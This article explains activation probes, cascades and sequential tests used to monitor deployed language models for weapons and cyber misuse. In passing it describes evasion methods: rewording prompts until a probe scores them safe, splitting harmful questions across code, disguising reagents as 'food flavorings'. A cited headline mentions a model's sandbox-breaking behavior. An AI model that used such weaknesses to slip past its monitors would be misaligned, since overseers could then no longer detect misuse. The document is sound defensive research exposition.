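# Affordable activation monitoring of deployed language models: cascades and sequential tests

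## How activation monitors work, what they cost and where they err

Large language models process text and continue it a small piece at a time. Companies that offer them to the public usually monitor the traffic, because some users want help with weapons or computer break-ins and because a model can produce harmful or false text even without such requests. A common monitor is a second language model that classifies every exchange, which works fairly well but is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra running cost at about 25% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku filters the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

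A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, while it processes text. In activation monitoring, a small classifier uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful, which adds almost no computation. The classifier errs too often to act alone, so designers mostly use it to decide which exchanges, and which moments within an exchange, need a check that takes more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs such classifiers in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. Anthropic has developed a system in which such a classifier screens all traffic.

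### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation contains 8,192 numbers. An activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so the word "bank" gets a different activation after text about rivers than after text about loans.

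A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors, and the simplest is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant and s the score for that token. Engineers find the weights from labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless, and adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did much the same for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical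 advice. They read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by comparing layers on training data.

The guarded model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues count roughly two operations per parameter for every token a language model processes, which comes to 140 billion operations in Llama-3.3-70B and 16 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes need between 8,192 and 16,384 operations per token. A probe therefore needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters. The comparison leaves out the computation used in training and assumes free access to the activations. Companies that run their own models have this access, unlike customers who only receive text through an interface.

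A probe scores tokens, but an operator usually wants one verdict per exchange. Averaging the token scores fails when the harmful passage is short and the text is long. Suppose an exchange of 10,000 tokens contains a dangerous passage of 20 tokens that each score 0.9, while every other token scores 0.02. The mean is 0.022, barely distinguishable from that of a harmless exchange. The maximum is 0.9, but a single stray token in a harmless text can also score that high.

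Cunningham and colleagues used a compromise, the exponential moving average, which gives a cluster of suspicious tokens more weight than an isolated one. At each token, the running value becomes the average of the new score and the previous running value, and the exchange's score is the highest running value reached. In the example, one stray token at 0.9 raises the running value only to 0.46, but four in a row raise it to about 0.85.

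Kramár and colleagues compared the plain mean with this moving average on requests for help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitored model. They trained the probes without long prompts and set the thresholds on short ones. The test set included prompts with a request buried among whole code repositories, some of them close to a million tokens long.

| Test set | Mean of token scores | Maximum of moving average |
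|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 5.41% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% |

The mean and the moving average perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the mean misses nearly every attack, while the moving average catches nearly all of them but flags 27 times as many harmless prompts. Any method that takes a maximum is prone to these false alarms, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold by accident. If one harmless token in a thousand scores too high, and these errors are independent, an exchange of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

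McKenzie and colleagues got a different ranking. The plain mean of the scores was among their best methods, and the maximum did well on only one set of medical dialogues. This is probably because their texts were short, at most about 4,000 tokens, and because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on all of it, while a request for an exploit can sit in one line. The best way to combine scores therefore depends on how the harm is spread through the text, and testing only on short examples will not show which way is best for long ones.

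### False alarms when harm is rare

The operator turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, ideally on a calibration set (labelled examples held back from training). The monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Researchers often prefer to summarize performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

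The rarer the harm, the lower a monitor's false positive rate must be. If ten of a million exchanges are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all ten, only about one in a thousand of its alarms is correct. A rate of 0.1% still produces about 1,000 false alarms, and the rate must fall to 0.001% before there are as few false alarms as harmful exchanges. If an alarm blocks the user or calls in a human reviewer, a rate much above 0.001% is intolerable.

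Probes fall far short of this. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike its training examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tested caught 55%. At those rates, the probe would flag about four of the ten harmful exchanges in the example and 10,000 harmless ones.

A high AUROC can hide this because false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the area. A monitor that caught nothing in that range would lose at most 0.01. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, a monitor that combined activations with signals observable from outside the model reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of harmful cases when allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%. That rate is thousands of times too high for the million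 exchanges. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), to catch 90% of a model's errors in calling outside software, probes had to flag about 34% of the correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% on models with about 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues replaced ordinary AUROC with a version computed on a logarithmic scale, in which false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%.

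Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. The largest test set in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments has 2,984 examples, half of them low-stakes, so a rate of 1% corresponds to about 15 texts. At a rate of 0.001%, a test set would need hundreds of thousands of harmless examples to yield a handful of errors on average.

A threshold can also miss its target false positive rate on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a threshold set for a 10% rate that produced 11.4% on test data. Larger shifts can follow when a company updates the guarded model but not the probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary, harmless updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC hardly changed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update raises every score by the same amount,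 AUROC stays the same but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. Resetting the threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. Estimating the correction from live traffic was less safe, because the share of harmful prompts in that traffic changes over time and an attacker can submit prompts to skew the estimate.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that their probe reacted to particular words. It classed a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency". A humorous tone or a harmless opening could also lower the score of a serious request. One such prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, then for instructions for harassing people in the street. They concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested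 could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Where a false alarm only triggers another check, they suggested that an operator could accept a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, at which the probes catch many more of the high-stakes requests.

### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which one that uses little compute scores every input and passes only some of them to one that uses more. The idea is much older than language models. In *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001), Viola and Jones built a face detector that had to examine a huge number of small windows in every image, almost none of which contained a face. They arranged classifiers in order of increasing complexity. The detector rejected a window as soon as it failed a stage and counted it as a face only if it passed every stage.

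Their arithmetic shows how weak stages can make a strong detector. Suppose a cascade has ten stages, and each keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces. The cascade then keeps 0.99¹⁰ of the faces, about 90%, and 0.3¹⁰ of the non-faces, about 0.0006%. At those rates, a cascade screening the million exchanges above would pass nine of the ten harmful ones and about six harmless ones. A single stage with a 30% false positive rate would pass about 300,000 harmless ones.

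The multiplication is valid here because Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the windows that earlier stages let through. A designer who has measured two monitors, each on all traffic, can multiply their rates only if their errors are independent. If they are, two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless exchanges will both flag 0.01% of them. If both react to the word "emergency", the joint figure could be as high as 1%. Later stages also receive harder cases, because earlier stages have already removed the easy ones, so Viola and Jones trained each new stage on the mistakes of the stages before it.

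Each stage of a cascade reduces both false positives and recall. A pure filter discards whatever its first stage rejects, so the recall of the whole system can never exceed the recall of that stage. If a probe passes 90% of harmful exchanges to a flawless second monitor, the system still catches only 90%. Viola and Jones therefore judged their early filter mainly by the share of faces it lost, and they lowered the first threshold until that share was close to zero. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) reports a first stage that kept every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the non-faces. Training does not produce such a classifier by default. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, points out that most learning methods minimise overall error, whereas a first stage needs extremely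 high recall and only a modest false positive rate.

Some cascades, such as Google's, let the first stage raise alarms itself and escalate only the prompts that score between two thresholds. They still cannot catch a harmful prompt that scores below the lower threshold. An attacker can exploit this by rewording a prompt until the first-stage probe scores it as safe, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the stronger model will then never process it.

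The cost of a two-stage cascade follows from a short formula:

average cost = C₁ + e × C₂

C₁ is the computation used by the first stage, C₂ is the computation used by the second, and e is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Cunningham and colleagues measure e on harmless examples only, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. Since they could not publish details of Anthropic's models, they set the probe's computation at an illustrative 0.1% of the guarded model's. Their second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. Monitoring therefore adds an average of 5.1% to the guarded model's computation at an escalation rate of 5%, and 20.1% at a rate of 20%. The second stage accounts for nearly all of this, so making the probe accurate enough to escalate less would save far more than reducing the probe's own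 computation.

The second stage need not be that large. By the operation counts of McKenzie and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter monitor uses about 11% as much compute per token as the 70-billion-parameter model it guards, so escalating 20% of traffic to it would add a little over 2% to the larger model's compute. Long exchanges take more compute to check, which the formula does not account for, and a probe that takes a maximum escalates them more often. An operator would therefore do better to measure the escalation rate in tokens.

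With more stages, each one adds its compute multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. Ten stages that use equal compute and each pass on 30% of their inputs need, on average, only 1.43 times as much compute as one stage. The finished detector in *Rapid Object Detection* had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, which were simple brightness comparisons, but it evaluated an average of only ten features per window.

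### Deciding while the text is still arriving

A cascade selects which exchanges to examine further, but a monitor that runs while the model is writing must also determine when to act. After each token it can raise an alarm, clear the text or wait for more evidence, which delays the decision. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) develops a procedure for such decisions, the sequential probability ratio test.

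The test compares two hypotheses, that the text is harmful and that it is harmless. For each observation it computes the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the observation's probability if the text is harmful divided by its probability if the text is harmless. Suppose scores between 0.7 and 0.8 occur on 6% of harmful tokens and 3% of harmless ones. Such a score is twice as probable if the text is harmful, so it contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A score three times as common in harmless text contributes −1.10 nats. The test adds up these contributions and stops when the total reaches an upper limit, which raises an alarm, or a lower limit, which clears the text.

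The limits depend only on the error rates that the operator will accept. If α is the probability of a false alarm on harmless text and β the probability of missing harmful text, then:

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)
lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the limits are about 4.55 and −2.99. The upper limit is farther from zero because the operator is less willing to accept a false alarm than a miss.

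The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives a formula for the average length of the test, which is the expected final sum divided by the average evidence per token. If harmful text yields 0.5 nats per token on average, the expected final sum is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99, or about 4.18, and dividing by 0.5 gives an average of 8.4 tokens before the test decides. The test raises an alarm on harmful text in all but one case in twenty, which it wrongly clears. Real averages are somewhat higher because the sum usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

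If the token scores follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart, they yield exactly 0.5 nats per token. A test that always reads a fixed number of tokens would then need 16 of them for the same error rates. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's test reduces the average number of observations by 50% or more in many cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, under either hypothesis, of all tests with error rates no higher than its own.

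A false-alarm probability of 1% per exchange is far too high for a million exchanges. Reducing it takes relatively few extra tokens, because the upper limit grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. Allowing one false alarm in 100,000 exchanges instead raises the upper limit from 4.55 to 11.46, and the average time to a decision on harmful text from about 8 tokens to about 21.

Wald's formulas for the average length of a sequential test assume that the observations are independent and the likelihood ratios correct, and both conditions are hard to meet with a language model. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its score s gives an estimate of the log-likelihood ratio, ln(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 0.62 adds 0.5 nats. But the estimate is only as good as the probe's probabilities, which McKenzie and colleagues found to be imperfect in their own probes.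 Dependence is a larger problem, because the activation at the fiftieth token already reflects the 49 before it. Adding up fifty scores as if each were new evidence therefore counts the same alarming phrase many times. With dependent observations, Wald's error limits still hold if the test uses the true likelihood ratio of the whole sequence, although his formulas for average length do not. If the test instead sums the token scores as though they were independent, even the error limits can fail.

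Wald's test also assumes that the text is harmful from the first token or not at all, so it may clear a reply that later turns harmful. CUSUM, a related method that resets its running sum to zero whenever the sum turns negative, suits such replies better, and researchers have used it to detect the start of a hallucination.

*WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) combined sequential tests with cascades in computer vision. It treated detection as a sequential decision in which both errors and time matter, and used Wald's test to set the cascade's thresholds from the tolerated error rates instead of by trial and error at every stage. After each measurement of an image window, the detector could reject the window, accept it or take another measurement. In a monitor for language models, the next observation may be another token, which adds delay, or a stronger classifier's output on the tokens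 already there, which requires more computation.

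## Anthropic's classifiers: a probe that screens all traffic

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" were separate language models, one that screened prompts and another that screened replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them on synthetic examples that followed a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and led to more refusals of harmless requests. A year later, Anthropic had a system that resists jailbreaks better for about 1% extra computation. It runs a probe on all traffic and a language model on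 about one exchange in eighteen.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for monitoring by reusing what the guarded model already computes. They tested three kinds of probe and a classifier that shares all but one layer with the guarded model, all on prompts about bioweapons. They left out replies because prompts contain most of the tokens that a monitor must process, and because a prompt classifier can share computation with the guarded model, which processes the same text.

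The mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt and applies its weights to that average, both in training and when scoring new prompts. The moving-average probe applies the same weights to each token separately, then takes the peak of an exponential moving average of the resulting scores. The suffix probe needs an extra instruction at the end of the prompt, which asks whether the conversation contains harmful biological information. It uses only the activation of the final token, where information relevant to the answer tends to collect.

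For the fourth classifier, they retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer to complete a similar instruction with "harmful" or "not". The copy shares all the earlier layers with the guarded model, which does not change. Engineers can therefore update the classifier without side effects on the product, which they could not do if they trained the guarded model itself to detect jailbreaks.

The baselines were separate language models of four sizes, which need 0.6% to 25% of the guarded model's computation. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises and 2,500 successful attacks from an earlier round of testing.

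| Classifier | Assumed extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate model costing 25% |

The mean probe and the moving-average probe differ only in how they combine token scores, so that choice alone improves performance more than tripling the size of a separate model does. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. On data like their training examples, the classifiers with retrained layers did noticeably worse than separate models that matched them on the test. Cunningham and colleagues infer that activations from a larger model generalise better to unfamiliar attacks.

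A plain probe adds no delay, because its inputs are ready as soon as the guarded model has processed the prompt. The suffix probe and the retrained layer delay the reply slightly while the model processes the extra instruction.

Cunningham and colleagues then used each classifier as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model, which would double the computation if it ran on every prompt. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut the computation for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

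A tenfold saving limits monitoring to 10% of the guarded model's computation. The probe uses 0.1%, so it can escalate up to 9.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25% and can escalate only 5.75%, but it generally gave better results because it selects prompts more accurately. If the limit is 5%, the retrained layer can escalate only 0.75% of harmless prompts, and the probe becomes the better first stage. These escalation limits depend on the computation assumed for each stage in the table.

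Some of the cascades slightly outperformed their own second stage running on every prompt, even though the first stage is a weaker classifier and can only reduce the number of prompts the second stage sees. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many of the second stage's false alarms and few of its correct detections.

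Suppose the large classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts at a threshold where it flags 1% of harmless ones, and 95% at a looser threshold where it flags 5%. Suppose also that a probe forwards 99.5% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones to the classifier, and that the two make independent errors. The designer can then use the looser threshold. The cascade flags 5% of the 20% of harmless prompts that the probe forwards, or 1% of all harmless prompts, and it catches 95% of the 99.5% of harmful prompts forwarded, or about 94.5% of all harmful prompts. The large classifier alone would catch 90% at the same false positive rate.

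The gain depends on the probe missing very few harmful prompts. At high first-stage thresholds, a cascade could do worse than its first stage alone, because it treated as harmless every prompt that the first stage did not pass on. The gain may also disappear against attackers who adapt to the probe, a case that Cunningham and colleagues did not test.

### Checking the prompt and the reply together

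Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, turned these ideas into a system for real traffic. They started from a weakness of the original design, in which one classifier processed only prompts and the other only replies. Some attackers scattered a dangerous question across harmless-looking functions in a codebase and told the model to put it together. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent without the prompt.

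Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the guarded model generates them, always with the whole conversation as context. It stores its computations on earlier text, so each new batch requires little extra computation. Testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair, because it used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to check replies, where the pair had used a smaller one.

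To reduce the cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models that both check exchanges. They trained the first stage from an internal model and the second from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large and as expensive. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own testing, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

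This cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, since the new second stage would have needed three times less computation even without a first stage. The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation because it still had to process every token of every exchange.

### Training a probe to act in mid-reply

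They next trained a linear probe to serve as the first stage. The probe combines the activations from every layer of the guarded model into one long vector, whereas McKenzie and colleagues used a single layer. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector has about 188,000 entries, and the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

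Using the vectors takes little computation, but storing them takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the vectors for a 1,000-token conversation would fill about 377 megabytes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them. They could also train several versions of the probe at once on the same recomputed activations.

The training labels pose a problem for a probe that must act before a reply is complete. Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe scores every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same 500 harmless tokens before one of them turns harmful. If every token counts equally in training, the harmful exchange pushes the scores on those shared tokens up and the other pushes them down, so harmless text ends up with scores around 0.5.

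Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. They worked with logits, which are the probe's weighted sums before it squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. A positive logit corresponds to a score above 0.5 and a negative one to a score below it. They first averaged each token's logit with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that a single odd token could not dominate. They then weighted each token's contribution to the training error, or loss, by a softmax formula:

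wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how much more weight high logits get than low ones. A very large τ weights all tokens almost equally, while a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

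Suppose the probe gives the first 500 tokens of an exchange a smoothed logit of −4 (a score of about 0.02) and the next 20 tokens a logit of 3 (about 0.95). A designer would want these scores if the exchange is harmful. With equal weights, however, the first 500 tokens carry 96% of the weight, and the loss is 3.87 because their low scores contradict the "harmful" label. Softmax weighting reduces their share to 2% and the loss to 0.14, so training does little to raise their scores.

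If the exchange is harmless, the same scores are a false alarm on 20 tokens. The loss is only 0.13 with equal weights, because 500 correct scores dilute the 20 wrong ones, but it is 2.98 with softmax weights. Softmax weighting therefore heavily penalizes the error that matters most in live use, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their logits would bring back the original problem, because confident harmless scores on the opening would count heavily. Training on the highest score reached so far imitates a live monitor more directly, but only the highest-scoring token then influences the probe's weights, and this version performed worse.

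In live use, the system replaces the average over 16 tokens with an exponential moving average, so it stores one running value between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not try the moving average in training because the simpler window already worked well.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the language model that had served as the first stage and nearly as well as the one trained from Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, removing the softmax weighting or using fewer layers made it worse.

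The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language models did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test gives little evidence of how the probe would perform on very long prompts, where Kramár and colleagues' moving average raised many false alarms.

### Combining the probe with a language model

In the 2025 cascades, the second stage made the final decision and the first stage's score no longer mattered. The production system keeps the probe's score. When it exceeds a threshold, the system runs an exchange classifier trained from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

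z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35, or −0.25. The classifier outweighs a fairly confident probe here only because its logit is farther from zero. With a classifier logit of −2, the result would be 0.20.

A combination helps most when its members make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less in how they ranked recorded jailbreak attempts than the two language models did. Accordingly, the probe and the classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while combining the two language models brought only a modest gain. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure the results. But equal weights came close to the best result, so the choice of weights probably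 made little difference.

This also means that a designer with unlimited computation, who could run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange, would still do better to include the probe.

### Where the savings come from

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, with the computation for the original pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic |
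|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last step in the table follows almost exactly from the cost formula for cascades. Let the price of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic be 1. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage costs a third of that and the second stage runs on 10% of traffic:

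1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. In the production system, the probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, the reported eightfold reduction in compute. Replacing the first stage with a probe that adds no compute, while still escalating 10% of traffic, would have reduced the total to 0.10, a 4.3-fold reduction. Lowering the escalation rate to 5.5% while keeping the old first stage would have reduced it only to 0.388, or by about 10%. Once the first stage adds no compute, however, the total is proportional to the escalation rate, so halving the rate halves the total.

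The paper also reports 40-fold and 100-fold reductions in compute, measured against different baselines. The 40-fold figure is relative to the single exchange classifier and comes from dividing 150 by 3.5. It reflects newer models and better engineering as well as the cascade. The original pair of classifiers used less compute than the exchange classifier, so the reduction relative to them is about 29-fold. Dividing the original overhead of 23.7% by 29 gives about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

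The hundredfold compute saving was measured on recorded exchanges, not live traffic. The experiment compared a cascade with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything, and the cascade resisted attacks at least as well. Since a cascade's second stage uses nearly all of its compute, a hundredfold saving implies that about 1% of exchanges were escalated. The production system escalates 5.5%, so its saving against the same baseline is about 18-fold. An operator planning a similar system should expect a saving closer to 18-fold than to 100-fold.

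The rounded figures are not all consistent. The newer classifier alone gave a threefold saving, and adding the first stage should have multiplied that by 2.3, for a total of about 7, but the reported total is 5.4.

### Comparing the refusal rates

Anthropic ran the production system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored exchanges without acting on the scores. It would have refused 0.05% of them, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers.

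However, the table shows that when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems unrelated to exchange classifiers, cascades or probes. Stricter thresholds are a likely cause, since they had set their version to flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. That setting is not comparable with any of the rates on production traffic.

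The four refusal rates in the table are the most comparable, although they come from different periods and from traffic to different Claude models. The production system refused 0.050% of exchanges, compared with 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. That is about 140 more refusals per million exchanges, but the production system uses an eighth of the compute and resists attacks better.

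A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. The probe escalates about 55,000 per million, so the combined score clears roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges. If only ten exchanges in a million are harmful, false alarms still outnumber correct refusals by about fifty to one.

### What the companies run now

OpenAI also uses cascades, but its first stage checks for a topic rather than an attack. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's 2025 system cards (reports published with new models) for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology and passes only related content to a classifier that takes more compute. OpenAI calls the first stage a "topical classifier model", not a probe, so this cascade may not use activations.

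Recognising biology is easier than recognising a disguised attempt to build a weapon, so a first stage that only detects the topic should miss less. But it requires more computation, because it escalates every question about biology, including a student's question about cell division. Its escalation rate can't fall below the share of traffic that concerns the topic. Anthropic's weapons probe is meant to pass over such harmless questions, which saves computation but requires the weaker classifier to make finer distinctions.

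For cybersecurity, Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It introduced six probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the probes flag potential misuse as the model responds, and that Anthropic was also expanding its ability to block traffic. In April, Anthropic limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to vetted partners. Probes monitored three categories of cyber use on that model, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of part of its system card.

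Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the cyber safeguards in more detail. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then evaluates the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges, then added variations that imitate likely jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent,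 because these make widespread abuse possible.

The final decision is difficult because much security work can help both attackers and defenders. A program that scans code for flaws can help the code's owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. Anthropic therefore trained the classifiers for the earlier Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cyber use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

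When the classifiers block a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. In Anthropic's tests of cyber skills, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. A false alarm now usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. This makes false alarms easier to tolerate, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 that it expected to block some benign work.

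Anthropic reduced Fable's blocks both before and after it released Fable 5.1. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, although virology and toxicology remained off limits. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The reported reductions are relative, so they do not show whether Fable blocks more or less often than the 0.05% measured for the weapons classifier.

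## Escalating only the uncertain cases: high-stakes requests and Gemini

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold, even when the score is very high. Other systems use the probe's score alone to clear low-scoring exchanges and flag high-scoring ones, and send only the rest to a language model. This rule, called uncertainty routing, reserves the language model for the exchanges the probe is most likely to get wrong, provided those are the ones with middling scores. McKenzie and colleagues tried it on high-stakes conversations, and Kramár and colleagues tried it on requests for help with cyberattacks.

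### Routing around the median

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested them on six collections from other sources: chatbot dialogues about harming others, sessions with software tools, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, statements about mental health, and prompts for testing a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each text as high- or low-stakes. The researchers dropped the texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and balanced each collection so that half of its texts were high-stakes.

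On development data, the best design was an attention probe, which uses one set of weights to score each token, as a linear probe does, and another to determine how much each score counts in the average for the whole text. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 on the six test collections, close to the 0.929 of Llama-3.3-70B with written instructions. It trailed the best language model by more in recall at a false positive rate of 1% (43% against 55%). A cascade could close some of this gap by running a language model on the texts that the probe gets wrong.

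The cascade ranks a batch of texts by probe score and sends the k% nearest the median rank to the language model. With k = 20, these are the texts between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Each escalated text receives the average of its probe score and its language model score, so scores of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.65. Every other text keeps its probe score.

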